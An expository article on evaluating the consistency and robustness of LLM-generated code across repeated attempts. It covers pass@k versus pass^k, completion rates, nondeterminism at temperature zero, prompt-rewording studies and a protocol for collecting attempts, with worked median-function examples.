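# Measuring the robustness of generated code by its consistency across repeated attempts

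## What repeated attempts show that a success rate does not

A language model that writes code may return a different program each time it receives the same request. Developers and researchers usually judge such a system by its success rate, the share of its programs that pass a set of tests. To measure consistency, an evaluator sends the same request several times and checks how many attempts yield a usable program, how similar the programs are as text, and how closely their behavior matches when run. Here, an attempt means one independent request for a solution to a task and everything the system returns.

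The variation comes from the way a model produces text. It writes a program one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software running the model draws one. That token becomes part of the input for the next step, so an early draw can affect all the later ones. For example, once a program has imported a library, later lines will probably call it. A setting called temperature controls how random each draw is, with higher values making unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn.

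Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but does not remove it, as Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*. They sent each of 829 programming problems to ChatGPT five times. At the default temperature of 1, 39.63% of the problems in HumanEval, a widely used set of Python exercises, had one attempt that passed every test and another that passed none. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current systems, but the same method can be used to test them.

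A test suite lists inputs with the outputs they should produce, and a program passes if it gets all of them right. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) argued for judging generated code this way instead of comparing its text with a reference solution, because a great many different programs compute the same function. The paper also introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. A pass on HumanEval therefore covers only a handful of inputs and leaves the program's behavior on others untested.

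Suppose someone asks ten times for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and seven of the ten attempts pass the tests. The success rate is 70%, but it doesn't show how the attempts differ. One of the three failures breaks off in the middle of the function. The other two mishandle lists of even length because, instead of averaging the two middle values, one returns the lower value and the other returns the upper. Among the seven that pass, some import Python's statistics module and others sort the list themselves. Given an empty list, which the tests don't include, some raise an error and others return nothing.

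### Correctness, consistency and robustness

A single program is correct if its output is right. Consistency is agreement among several attempts, and robustness means that behaviour holds up when something in the situation changes. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines consistency as stability when the same task is repeated, and robustness as stability when the inputs or environment change. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) measures robustness directly, as the expected smallest change to a task description that makes the resulting code wrong. Whether repeating an unchanged prompt can test robustness depends on what else varies between the attempts.

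A system can be consistent and wrong. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark of cloud infrastructure code, defines "success consistency" as 1 minus the gap between the best and worst attempts at a task. A task that fails every time scores 1, the same as a task that succeeds every time, so a consistency score should be reported with the success rate.

Three measures of consistency recur below. The completion rate is the share of attempts that reach a stated stage, such as producing a program that the evaluator can extract from the response and parse. Textual consistency is the mean similarity of the program texts over all pairs of attempts at a task. Execution-outcome consistency is how far programs from different attempts agree when run, either in their verdicts or in their outputs. These names are descriptive, not standard terms. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, report an "output equivalence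 rate", which is not the same measure as the success consistency in *SWE-InfraBench*, so a score is hard to interpret without its formula.

Generated code can compile every time and still often be incorrect. *Is there a future for models in the LLM era?* (2026) reports three configurations of a code generator in which every program compiled. In one of them, the estimated chance that five attempts would all pass at the project level was 0.74%.

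Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026) reviewed 24 empirical studies in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*. Eighteen measured functional correctness or validity (whether code compiles or executes), but only seven measured anything in the category of reliability, robustness and consistency.

### Two probabilities from the same attempts

When evaluators repeat attempts, they most often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The stricter pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service, reasoning that an airline's booking system has to work for every customer.

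Both come from the same data. Suppose an evaluator makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed. Write C(a,b) for the number of ways to choose b items out of a, which is zero when b is larger than a. Among the n attempts there are C(n,k) possible groups of k. Of these, C(n−c,k) consist entirely of failures and C(c,k) entirely of successes. Hence:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

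For the median task, n = 10 and c = 7. With k = 3, there are 120 groups of three attempts. Only one group contains all three failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 1/120, or 0.99. Thirty-five groups contain only successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 0.29. Reported alone, these figures would give very different impressions of the same ten attempts.

The counting formulas give unbiased estimates of pass@k and pass^k, provided that the attempts are independent and share the same settings. Raising the observed rate to a power instead gives 1 − 0.3³ = 0.97 for pass@3 and 0.7³ = 0.34 for pass^3. On average, this method puts pass@k too low and pass^k too high, a bias that Chen and colleagues showed for pass@k. The observed rate scatters around the true one, and because a power is a curved function, the errors do not cancel. With k = 1 both counting formulas reduce to c/n, the ordinary success rate. For a benchmark,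 evaluators compute the value for each task and then average over tasks.

Pass@k also assumes that a person or a test suite can recognise a correct program among the k attempts. Chen and colleagues generated 100 programs per problem with a version of Codex, which solved 77.5% of HumanEval when the tests themselves selected the program. When they instead chose the program with the highest average token probability, it solved 44.5%, not far above the 37.7% from a single attempt. They also found, for one smaller model, that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when one success is enough, so tuning a system for a high pass@k can make it less consistent.

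The model that solves the most tasks within five attempts is not always the most consistent. In *SWE-InfraBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest pass@5, at 47%, but its results varied more between attempts than those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which stood out for high average correctness.

### What the average leaves out

A success rate is an average over tasks and attempts, so it does not show which attempts failed on which tasks. A steady system and an erratic one could each make five attempts at ten tasks and both have a success rate of 60%. If the steady system solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four, its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 60%. If the erratic system solves every task on three of its five attempts, its pass@3 is 100% and its pass^3 is 10%. This difference matters most to someone who runs the system once and uses what it returns. Users of the steady system can learn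 from experience which tasks to give it, but an earlier success with the erratic system is a poor guide to whether the next attempt will succeed.

Real systems fall in between. In τ-bench, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt, but only about 25% in all eight attempts. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, it would have completed about 2% in all eight (0.61⁸), so much of the failure must have been concentrated in particular tasks.

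An average success rate can also hide differences between repeats of an experiment. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes five repeats of an experiment with a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. The average pass@1 stayed between 65.8% and 66.5%, which the paper treats as strong evidence of robustness. This is decent evidence that the average is stable. Most tasks probably also had the same result each time, because if each of several hundred tasks had an independent 66% chance of passing on every run, the average would vary by more than a point from run to run. But if ten tasks changed from pass to fail and ten others changed from fail to pass, the average would stay the same, and anyone who wants to build on a particular solved task needs to know which ones changed. The paper's significance test adds little, because if it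 compared the five benchmark scores of one run with the five of another, its p-value could never have fallen below 0.0625.

Programs can also fail in different ways. On the list [1, 2, 3, 4], one of the faulty median programs returns 2, the other returns 3, and the truncated attempt returns nothing. The test suite records all three only as failures, but a reviewer would want to tell them apart because the remedies differ. A longer output limit might fix the truncated attempt, whereas three programs that all returned 3 would suggest a shared misunderstanding, which a clearer request could perhaps fix. For this reason, Ouyang and colleagues kept the output of every test, which let them compare two programs even when both had failed.

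Programs that pass the same tests need not be interchangeable. One attempt at a median function may use the statistics module, while another is written by hand. The two depend on different code and may treat an empty list differently, so someone who has reviewed the first has learned little about the second. Such differences matter more when they affect security. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) compares C++ code from models and from people, and uses three independent solutions per model and task to check whether a vulnerability is characteristic of the model or particular to one sample. If vulnerability rates differ between samples, a benchmark with one program per task may misstate how safe the model's code usually is.

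Few earlier studies accounted for the variation between attempts. Ouyang and colleagues examined 76 papers on code generation with language models and found that 21.1% considered it in their experiments.

### Seventeen tasks in finite element analysis

Finite element analysis is a standard engineering method for computing how a structure bends, stretches or vibrates. It divides the structure into small elements and solves approximate equations over them. Errors in such code are easy to miss, since a faulty program can run without an error message and return plausible numbers. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, a preprint dated 20 November 2026, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune measured how often current models write this code correctly and how often they do so repeatedly.

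Each of the 17 tasks gave the model a Python function signature and a detailed description of the computation. A submitted function succeeded if its output matched that of a reference implementation on every input in a fixed set. Some tasks are variants of the same problem with more or less of the supporting code supplied, so the 17 tasks cover 11 distinct problems. Fifteen models each made five attempts at every task, for 85 attempts per model. Each attempt was a single response, with no chance to run the code.

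Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest single-attempt success rate, at 87.1%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 had the lowest, at 32.9%. Two models in the middle show what repeated attempts add. Gemma 4 31B succeeded on 45 of its 85 attempts and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 on 44, so their success rates are nearly equal. But Gemma solved eight tasks every time and five tasks never, while DeepSeek V4 Pro solved six every time and only two never. Gemma's pass@3 is 62.9% and its pass^3 is 47.1%, compared with 73.5% and 36.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A user who can reliably check programs would choose DeepSeek V4 Pro, and a user who can't would probably choose Gemma.

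Hamdi and colleagues then let six of the models run and revise their code before submitting it. They used two harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. SimpleAgent, which they wrote for the study, only lets a model run Python or submit its code. OpenHands is a general open-source framework with a terminal, persistent files, a browser and internet access. Both allowed up to two million tokens and two hours per attempt.

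| System | Single-attempt success | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, single pass | 78.8% | 90.6% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, SimpleAgent | 85.9% | 96.5% | 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenHands | 84.7% | 91.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, single pass | 54.1% | 70.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, SimpleAgent | 57.6% | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenHands | 56.5% | 76.5% | 37.6% |

SimpleAgent raised pass@3 for all six models but pass^3 for only four. GPT-5.6 Luna gained ten points on pass@3 and nothing on pass^3, so running its own code helped it solve more tasks in at least one of three attempts, but not in all three.

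Claude Opus 5 with SimpleAgent solved 13 of the 17 tasks on all five attempts, and the other four on one, two, two and three attempts. Its 96.5% means that three attempts would nearly always include a correct function, but identifying that function requires the reference outputs, which a working engineer would not have. Its 77.1% comes almost entirely from the 13 tasks it solved every time (13/17 is 76.5%), so it does not mean that each task has a 77% chance of three straight successes.

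Even the 13 may have true success rates well below 100%, since a task with a true rate of 80% would succeed in all five attempts about a third of the time. The 1.7-point gap on pass^3 between SimpleAgent and OpenHands amounts to three tenths of one task, too little to rank the two. Neither the count of 13 nor pass^3 measures whether the successful functions resemble one another, whether the failed ones returned the same wrong numbers, or what any of them would do on other inputs. The task descriptions never changed between attempts, so the results also don't show how much the wording matters.

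Two models can have the same score but fail for different reasons. On a task that models the separation of two bonded surfaces, Kimi K3 went from five single-pass successes to none with OpenHands because all five attempts used up the token budget before submitting anything. GPT-5.6 Luna had the same drop on a structural dynamics task, but it submitted a finished function every time. A larger budget might have helped Kimi K3, but there is no obvious way it would have helped Luna.

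Hamdi and colleagues examined why agents that could test their code still submitted wrong answers. Three language models classified the 249 completed attempts that failed, and a fourth settled disagreements. They judged that 73.1% of these attempts had inadequate test coverage and that 70.3% relied on generic checks, such as whether a matrix is symmetric, which a wrong program can also pass. In 28.5%, the agent's test shared an unvalidated assumption or an error with the code it was testing. The researchers acknowledge that the judges may have misclassified some cases, but the two most common problems appeared in the failures of all six models.

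These findings led them to try a split arrangement, in which one model wrote the code and another wrote tests for it without seeing the source. With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, pass@3 reached 97.6% and pass^3 reached 88.8%, the highest values in the study. Working alone in a single pass, the two models had reached a pass^3 of 68.8% and 79.4%. Neither model was run alone in SimpleAgent, so some of the gain may come from being able to execute code rather than from the split. Still, pass^3 rose much further than pass@3, which was already 93.5% for the same two models in a single pass.

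## Deciding what varies between attempts

An evaluator first chooses what to hold fixed between attempts. In the simplest design, the evaluator sends the same prompt several times in quick succession. The model and settings also stay the same, so the programs differ only because of the random sampling of tokens and small numerical differences in the computation. The evaluator can also reword the prompt without changing its meaning, so that the programs vary with the wording as well. Repeating the prompt on other days or with other versions of the model shows whether an earlier result still holds.

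Ten attempts at the median function in one afternoon show how often that particular request fails, but not whether a different phrasing would fail more often or whether the provider's next update will change the result.

Changes over time are the hardest to interpret, because a provider may alter the model, its hidden instructions or the hardware without notice. OpenAI's documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Seed param and reproducible output do not work*, describes a "system fingerprint" that identifies the configuration behind a response. If the fingerprint has changed since last month, and the pass rate has changed by more than it differs between two batches of attempts made on the same day, the service is a likely cause.

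### The dispute over "robustness"

Researchers disagree about whether repeating an identical prompt tests robustness at all. Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, argue that it would "primarily capture decoding randomness", where decoding is the step that turns probabilities into tokens. To measure how sensitive a model is to small changes in its input, they made five altered versions of each prompt and generated one program from each. The 29 kinds of alteration included typing errors, synonyms, a changed function name, and a "for" loop rewritten as a "while" loop. The problems were in Java, C++ and JavaScript, with more than 700 tests per problem on average.

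Under their strictest measure, a model gets credit for a problem only if all five programs pass. For Incoder-1B, a small early model, some changes to the Java task descriptions cut the score by up to 90% compared with the original prompts.

The usual meaning of robustness supports their position, as does an ISO definition that Paul and colleagues cite, because repeating an identical prompt changes no circumstance that a user would notice. But decoding randomness affects users too. Someone who asks for a median function gets one sample from one wording of the prompt, and if the program is wrong, it hardly matters to them whether the sampling or the wording caused the error.

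A test of how wording affects generated code also has to account for random sampling. Rabbi and colleagues describe their evaluation as greedy, which would mean the model always takes the most probable token. But they set the temperature to 0.2 and note that identical prompts still produced varied programs. With only one program per wording, a failure after a change in wording may be due to chance.

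Suppose a model solves every problem 90% of the time, whatever the wording. The chance that all five programs pass is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so the score under the strict measure would drop by about a third even though the wording had no effect. Under a looser measure that requires three passes out of five, the same model would appear to improve, from 90% to 99%. Rabbi and colleagues saw slight improvements for Java under the looser measure and suggest that altered prompts sometimes work better, but the counting rule could produce the same result. At a temperature of 0.2, the model probably solves most problems every time or never, so the distortion would be smaller than in this example. Its size could be measured by running the unaltered prompt five times and scoring the results by the same rule.

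The search procedure that Paul and colleagues propose has a similar weakness. It tries altered prompts in order of their distance from the original and stops at the first failure. If every call had a 5% chance of failing regardless of wording, the search would stop after about 20 prompts on average, and the distance it reported would partly reflect chance.

### Several wordings, several attempts at each

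A nested design can separate the two effects. The evaluator writes several wordings and makes several attempts at each, for example four wordings with five attempts each. The 20 attempts form 190 pairs, of which 40 share a wording and 150 do not. Two attempts agree if both pass the tests or both fail. The evaluator then calculates agreement separately for pairs that share a wording and pairs that do not.

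The table shows two invented systems that each pass on 14 of 20 attempts at the median task.

| System | Passes per wording, out of 5 | Agreement within a wording | Agreement between wordings | Agreement over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 4, 0 | 36/40 = 0.90 | 70/150 = 0.47 | 106/190 = 0.56 |
| B | 4, 4, 3, 3 | 20/40 = 0.50 | 86/150 = 0.57 | 106/190 = 0.56 |

The success rate and the overall agreement are the same for both systems. System A is consistent when the wording stays the same, but one wording fails every time, so its developer should find out what is wrong with that wording. With system B, any attempt may fail, and rewording the request would probably not help. For system B, agreement between wordings is slightly higher than agreement within them, which can easily happen by chance with so few attempts.

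The expected gap between the two kinds of agreement is the squared difference between the wordings' pass rates. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances of passing with each wording. Two attempts at the first wording agree with probability p₁² + (1−p₁)², and likewise for the second. One attempt at each agrees with probability p₁p₂ + (1−p₁)(1−p₂). Subtracting this from the average of the two within-wording values gives (p₁−p₂)². The expected gap is therefore zero when the wordings work equally well, but it is also small when they differ moderately. Pass rates of 70% and 80% produce a gap of only 0.01, so it is useful to report the pass rate for each wording as well.

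*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) comes close to this design, but it tests agents that book travel and handle support tickets rather than code generation. Each model attempted 20 tasks at three levels of rewording, with and without injected tool faults, using two agent designs and two runs of each combination. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% with the heaviest rewording. Two runs per combination allow only one comparison, which is enough to estimate an average effect over many tasks but not enough to measure agreement on any one task.

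The wordings also have to mean the same thing. If "median" becomes "middle value", the prompt no longer specifies how to handle a list of even length, and a program that returns the lower of the two middle values is arguably correct. Rabbi and colleagues had two people rate 300 pairs of original and altered prompts for similarity of meaning. The average rating was about 0.95 out of 1, but the raters agreed only weakly. Their Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.06 to 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the automatic alterations are also unlike anything a developer would type, such as changing "input list" to "input stimulation list".

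The kinds of rewording an evaluator picks can decide which model looks robust. *EvaLooop* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tried three alterations on 13 models. Adding labels such as "Task:" and "Test Case:" cut the pass@1 of deepseek-coder-7b-instruct-v1.5 from 64.6% to 1.1%, while padding the prompt with wordy instructions left it at 63.8%. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct fell from 76.2% to only 75.1% with the labels, but to 54.5% with the padding. Most of the other models hardly changed. Averaging over alterations would hide these differences, so each kind needs its own result. The fall to 1.1% may also mean that the model answered in a format the evaluation software couldn't read, which a completion rate would reveal.

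### Loops and equivalent requests

Because of these contradictory results, Fang and colleagues let the model produce the new wordings itself. The model writes a program from a description, describes that program, writes another program from the new description, and so on until the code fails its tests. A model's score is the average number of loops it completes before failing. Across 96 models on MBPP Plus, a set of short Python problems, pass@1 fell by 2.65 to 47.62 percentage points within ten loops. The models that started best did not always last longest. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 began behind OpenAI's o-series models but had the highest loop score.

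In one example, OpenAI's o3-mini had to write a program that checks whether a list forms a complete run of consecutive integers. Its first program correctly rejected lists with repeated numbers. By the fifth loop, the description no longer mentioned repeats, and the program accepted them. Fang and colleagues call the new description equivalent to the original, but a programmer could reasonably read it differently, so the error may lie in the summary rather than the code. Because the loop measures summarizing and coding together, it suits a developer building a system in which models work from each other's output, but it is less informative for someone who only wants code.

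Chance failures also end some runs of loops early. A model with a 98% chance of passing each loop, whatever the description, would pass all ten only 82% of the time. Fang and colleagues found that the ranking of models barely changed with the sampling temperature (the rank correlations were above 0.95), which suggests that the ranking is reliable. To learn how much of a model's decline comes from the changing descriptions, an evaluator could make ten attempts at the original description and count how often all ten pass.

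*MuCoCo* (Chua, Lwin and Soremekun, 2026) changes a task in ways that should leave the program's behavior intact, such as renaming a variable, turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop, or replacing 5 with 4 + 1. It gives a model both versions and compares the results. The two results are inconsistent if only one is correct, if only one is valid, or if both are wrong but fail different tests. The last condition catches differences that a comparison of pass and fail would miss. Chua and colleagues call this property consistency and distinguish it from robustness, but Rabbi and colleagues use "robustness" for much the same thing, so a reader can't tell from the term alone what a study varied.

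Of 147,935 such pairs, 14.82% were inconsistent. The rate was 2.92% for GPT-5 and 21.22% for Llama 3.1. It was higher for writing code (27.15%) than for predicting the input that would give a certain output (6.65%). These rates combine the effect of the change with any randomness in decoding, which can be large. If each attempt at the median task has a 70% chance of passing, then in 42% of pairs of attempts at the same prompt, one will pass and the other will fail (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A fair baseline would be how often two attempts at the original task have different results.

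### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output

ChatGPT's programs varied even at temperature 0, which should make decoding greedy and the output repeatable. Other models' answers vary too. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran sets of multiple-choice questions ten times on each of five models, with the temperature at 0 and a fixed seed, the number that initializes the random generator. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. On college mathematics with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same answer all ten times for half of the questions, but didn't produce the same text all ten times for any question. The study included no code and its models are now old, but it found that longer responses varied more, and programs are usually longer than answers to multiple-choice questions.

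The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just large enough that adding it to 1 rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each addition rounds back down.

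A model calculates the probability of each token from a large number of such sums. Tiny differences don't matter when one token is far ahead, but they can change the choice when two are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. Once two runs differ by a token, the rest of the text can diverge.

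The order of addition varies because a server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch affects how the software splits up each sum. The output of one request can therefore depend on how busy the server is. In 2023 Ouyang and colleagues offered only hypotheses for the variation at temperature 0, including floating-point errors and unreliable calculations on graphics processors (GPUs). Two years later the company Thinking Machines Lab argued, in a post quoted by Willison (2025), that changes in load, and therefore in batch size, are the main cause in nearly all hosted models. A small check by Atil and colleagues fits this explanation, since Llama-3-8B gave identical results when they ran it on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimizations.

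Yuan and colleagues measured the effect by running models with greedy decoding on 12 setups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On the easy problems in LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the accuracy of two small reasoning models had standard deviations of 1.7 and 2.3 percentage points across the setups in bfloat16. With 32-bit numbers, both standard deviations were below 0.4 points. Higher precision makes near-ties less likely to flip, but they still can.

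Engineers can now remove the effect of batching, but doing so slows the model down. One method uses batch-invariant kernels, GPU routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that these kernels gave identical output in 1,000 runs of the model Qwen3-8B with an overhead of about 61.5%, which the developers of the serving software SGLang later reduced to about 34%. *BlockLock* (2026) describes an alternative that fixes the shape of the batch and keeps the standard routines. *Vosti* (2026) notes that SGLang, its rival vLLM and DeepSeek's own software have related modes, but *CoRun* (2026) points out that the standard modes of SGLang and vLLM can still produce output that depends on the batch. Even with batch-invariant kernels, results can differ between GPU architectures, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM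 Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that the slowdown is why deterministic operation is still mostly limited to debugging and verification. Someone who runs an open model on their own hardware can therefore get the same program every time, but customers of hosted services usually can't count on this.

Customers can't set the temperature to 0 on many hosted models. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, states in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, and it gives the same warning for Claude Sonnet 5. A request that sets the temperature to 0 still succeeds, so an evaluator may believe the setting took effect when it didn't. OpenAI's service rejects such a request, at least for GPT-5 mini. A user in the forum thread *GPT-5 models* quotes an error message saying that only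 the default value of 1 is allowed.

Repeatable output can still be wrong, and a low temperature can hide what a model is able to do. In *Studying How Configurations Impact Code Generation in LLMs*, Donato, Mariani and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for each of 548 Java methods ten times at each of four temperatures. One fairly simple method checks whether the rows of a matrix differ in length. GPT-4o failed all ten attempts to write it at temperature 0, but could produce a passing version at 1.2 and 2.0.

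### A protocol for collecting attempts

The steps below apply whether the evaluator repeats one prompt or several wordings.

1. Use the settings that users will have, including the temperature, the output limit and any standing instructions. Donato and colleagues found that top-p, which limits the draw to the most probable tokens, affected results more than temperature did, so record both.
2. Start a fresh session for every attempt. If the model can see its previous program it may copy or correct it, and the attempts are no longer independent. Small differences also build up over a conversation, even at temperature 0, as *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports.
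3. Disable response caches. These store earlier replies, so a repeated prompt may simply return the first program again and create false agreement. A prompt cache only reuses the processing of the input, and can stay on if users will have it.
4. Log the exact model version, the provider, the time, all settings, and the seed and system fingerprint if the service supplies them. Even a matching seed and fingerprint don't guarantee matching output, as Microsoft warns its customers.
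5. Save every complete response before extracting or running any code. A generated program may hang or overwrite files. If the extraction script turns out to have a bug, the evaluator can also fix it and process the same responses again, whereas new attempts would be different programs.
6. Alternate between wordings instead of finishing one before starting the next. Otherwise, a change in the service halfway through would look like an effect of wording.

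### How many attempts to make

Five attempts will usually miss a rare fault. If a fault appears in each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1−p)ⁿ. When p is 5%, that chance is 0.23 with five attempts and 0.64 with 20. The number of attempts needed for a 95% chance is the logarithm of 0.05 divided by the logarithm of 1−p, rounded up, which is 59 for the same fault.

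| Probability of the fault | Seen in 5 attempts | Seen in 20 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.99 | 14 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.88 | 29 |
| 5% | 0.23 | 0.64 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 299 |

These figures assume that the evaluator would recognize the fault. If a median function mishandles an empty list, more attempts will not reveal the fault unless someone runs the function on an empty list.

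Making 59 attempts at each of the 164 problems in HumanEval would take 9,676 requests. Fewer are enough to show whether rare faults are common across a benchmark. If each of 100 tasks had a fault that appeared in 5% of attempts, five attempts per task would expose it on about 23 of them. But five clean attempts at one task are weak evidence that the task has no such fault, so it makes sense to save the larger numbers for programs where a failure would be serious.

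The best way to divide attempts among wordings depends on where the fault comes from. If every wording has the same 5% chance of producing it, 20 attempts have a 0.64 chance of finding it however the evaluator divides them. If instead 5% of wordings trigger the fault every time and the rest never do, 20 wordings tried once each still have a 0.64 chance of including a bad one, but four wordings tried five times each have only a 0.19 chance. This favors the design that Rabbi and colleagues chose, at least for finding faults. That design can't show whether the wording caused them, so the evaluator should then repeat the wordings that failed, along with the original prompt.

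## Counting the attempts that yield a usable program

Before comparing programs, an evaluator has to count the attempts that produced one. An attempt can fail at several stages. The model has to return a response, and the evaluator's script has to find the code in it, since models often surround a program with explanation. The code then has to parse, meaning that it follows the language's grammar, or compile if the language requires that. Finally, the program has to finish running on a given input without crashing or hanging. The completion rate can differ depending on the stage at which the evaluator counts attempts.

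Take five attempts at the median function, few enough to check by hand:

```python
# A
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    n = len(s)
    if n % 2:
        return s[n//2]
    return (s[n//2-1]+s[n//2])/2

# B
import statistics
def median(xs):
    return statistics.median(xs)

# C
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    return s[len(s)//2]

# D
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    return s[(len(s)-1)//2]
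```

The fifth attempt, E, hit the token limit partway through a line. A and B are correct. On a list of even length, C returns the upper of the two middle values and D returns the lower.

| Stage | Attempts that reach it | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A response arrives | A, B, C, D, E | 5/5 |
| The script finds code | A, B, C, D, E | 5/5 |
| The code parses | A, B, C, D | 4/5 |
| The program runs to the end on [1, 2, 3, 4] | A, B, C, D | 4/5 |
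| It returns the right answer, 2.5 | A, B | 2/5 |

The completion rate, measured at parsing, is 4/5, but only two of the five programs are correct. A stricter script that requires a marker at the end of the code would have excluded E one stage earlier.

Parsing does not catch every truncated program. If A had stopped after its fifth line, it would still parse and return the right median for lists of odd length, but it would return nothing for the rest. Most services report why the model stopped writing, so the evaluator should check that as well.

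Parsing is also a weaker test than compiling. A Python program with a misspelled variable name parses and crashes only when that line runs, whereas a Java compiler rejects a program with the same mistake.

Whether a program passes the last stage, running to the end, depends on the input. All four complete programs raise an error on an empty list, which is arguably the right response because an empty list has no median. It makes sense to use an ordinary input when counting this stage, and to consider errors on unusual inputs when comparing outputs.

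### Programs that run but are wrong

*PolyCodeEval* (2026), a benchmark that covers several programming languages, reports three rates. The build rate is the share of all tasks whose code compiles. The test pass rate is the share of tests passed, averaged only over tasks whose code compiles. The full pass rate is the share of all tasks whose code compiles and passes every test.

Suppose the median function has four tests, two with odd-length lists and two with even-length lists. With parsing as the build stage, the build rate is 80%. A and B pass all four tests while C and D pass two each, so the test pass rate is 75%. The full pass rate is 40%. Someone who saw only the 75% might not realize that most attempts failed to produce a correct function.

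A system whose programs run without errors more often can still succeed on fewer tasks. Zhang and Sun (2026) measured both rates in *SciNav*, using data analysis tasks from four scientific fields. They compared Self-Debug, which revises a program in response to error messages, with their own agent, SciNav, which writes several candidate programs and chooses between them in pairs. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Self-Debug's programs ran without errors on 84.3% of tasks and succeeded on 22.5%, while SciNav's ran on 72.5% and succeeded on 25.5%.

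These averages come with no measure of spread, so the three-point difference in success may be noise. The gap between the share of programs that run and the share that succeed is far too large to be noise. Self-Debug had up to ten debugging steps and SciNav had three, which probably explains why more of Self-Debug's programs ran. A crash gives the model an error message to work from, but a wrong number usually doesn't.

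### What compile@k measures

Compile@k applies the pass@k formula to compilation, giving the probability that at least one of k attempts compiles. *SolContractEval* (2025), a benchmark for the smart contract language Solidity, calculates it for each problem and averages the results. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) uses the same kind of estimate, with ten samples per task. But *Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs* (2026) defines Compilation@k as the share of code samples that compile "within k rounds", a phrase that could also describe repeated repairs of one program.

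Like pass@k, compile@k can hide inconsistency when k is above 1. Four of the five median attempts parse, so the equivalent score for parsing is 0.8 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2. The pass^k formula gives 0.6 for k = 2.

*Is there a future for models in the LLM era?* evaluates three configurations of an agent system that turns older Java applications into web applications. All three had a compile@k of 100% at every k, but the share of projects that passed every test was 62.5% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the code and 37.5% in both configurations that used Kimi K2.5, a cheaper model. One of the Kimi projects compiled but passed only 46 of its 229 tests.

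The perfect compile scores are not surprising, because the agents could compile and repair their code, and the paper gives compiling without errors as an example of a stopping condition. The scores are also weak evidence of consistency, because each configuration generated each of the eight projects only once, so the n in the formula counts different projects, not repeated attempts at one. The 0.74% chance of five successes, which is (3/8)⁵, has the same problem because it describes five random picks from the eight projects. The figure would be the same if three projects always passed and five never did, even though every project's result would then be perfectly predictable.

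### Tasks that are partly complete

A yes-or-no completion rate treats an agent that finishes six of a task's ten steps the same as one that finishes none. In *MDCrow*, Campbell, Cox and colleagues (2025) counted completed subtasks instead. MDCrow is an agent that sets up and analyzes molecular dynamics simulations, which calculate how molecules move. The researchers wrote ten tasks that needed one to ten subtasks each, and gave each model every task twice, once as a conversational request and once as an ordered list of steps.

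The measure of robustness is the coefficient of variation, across tasks, of the percentage of subtasks completed. This is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so a lower value means more even performance. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B had lower values than the Claude models of the time.

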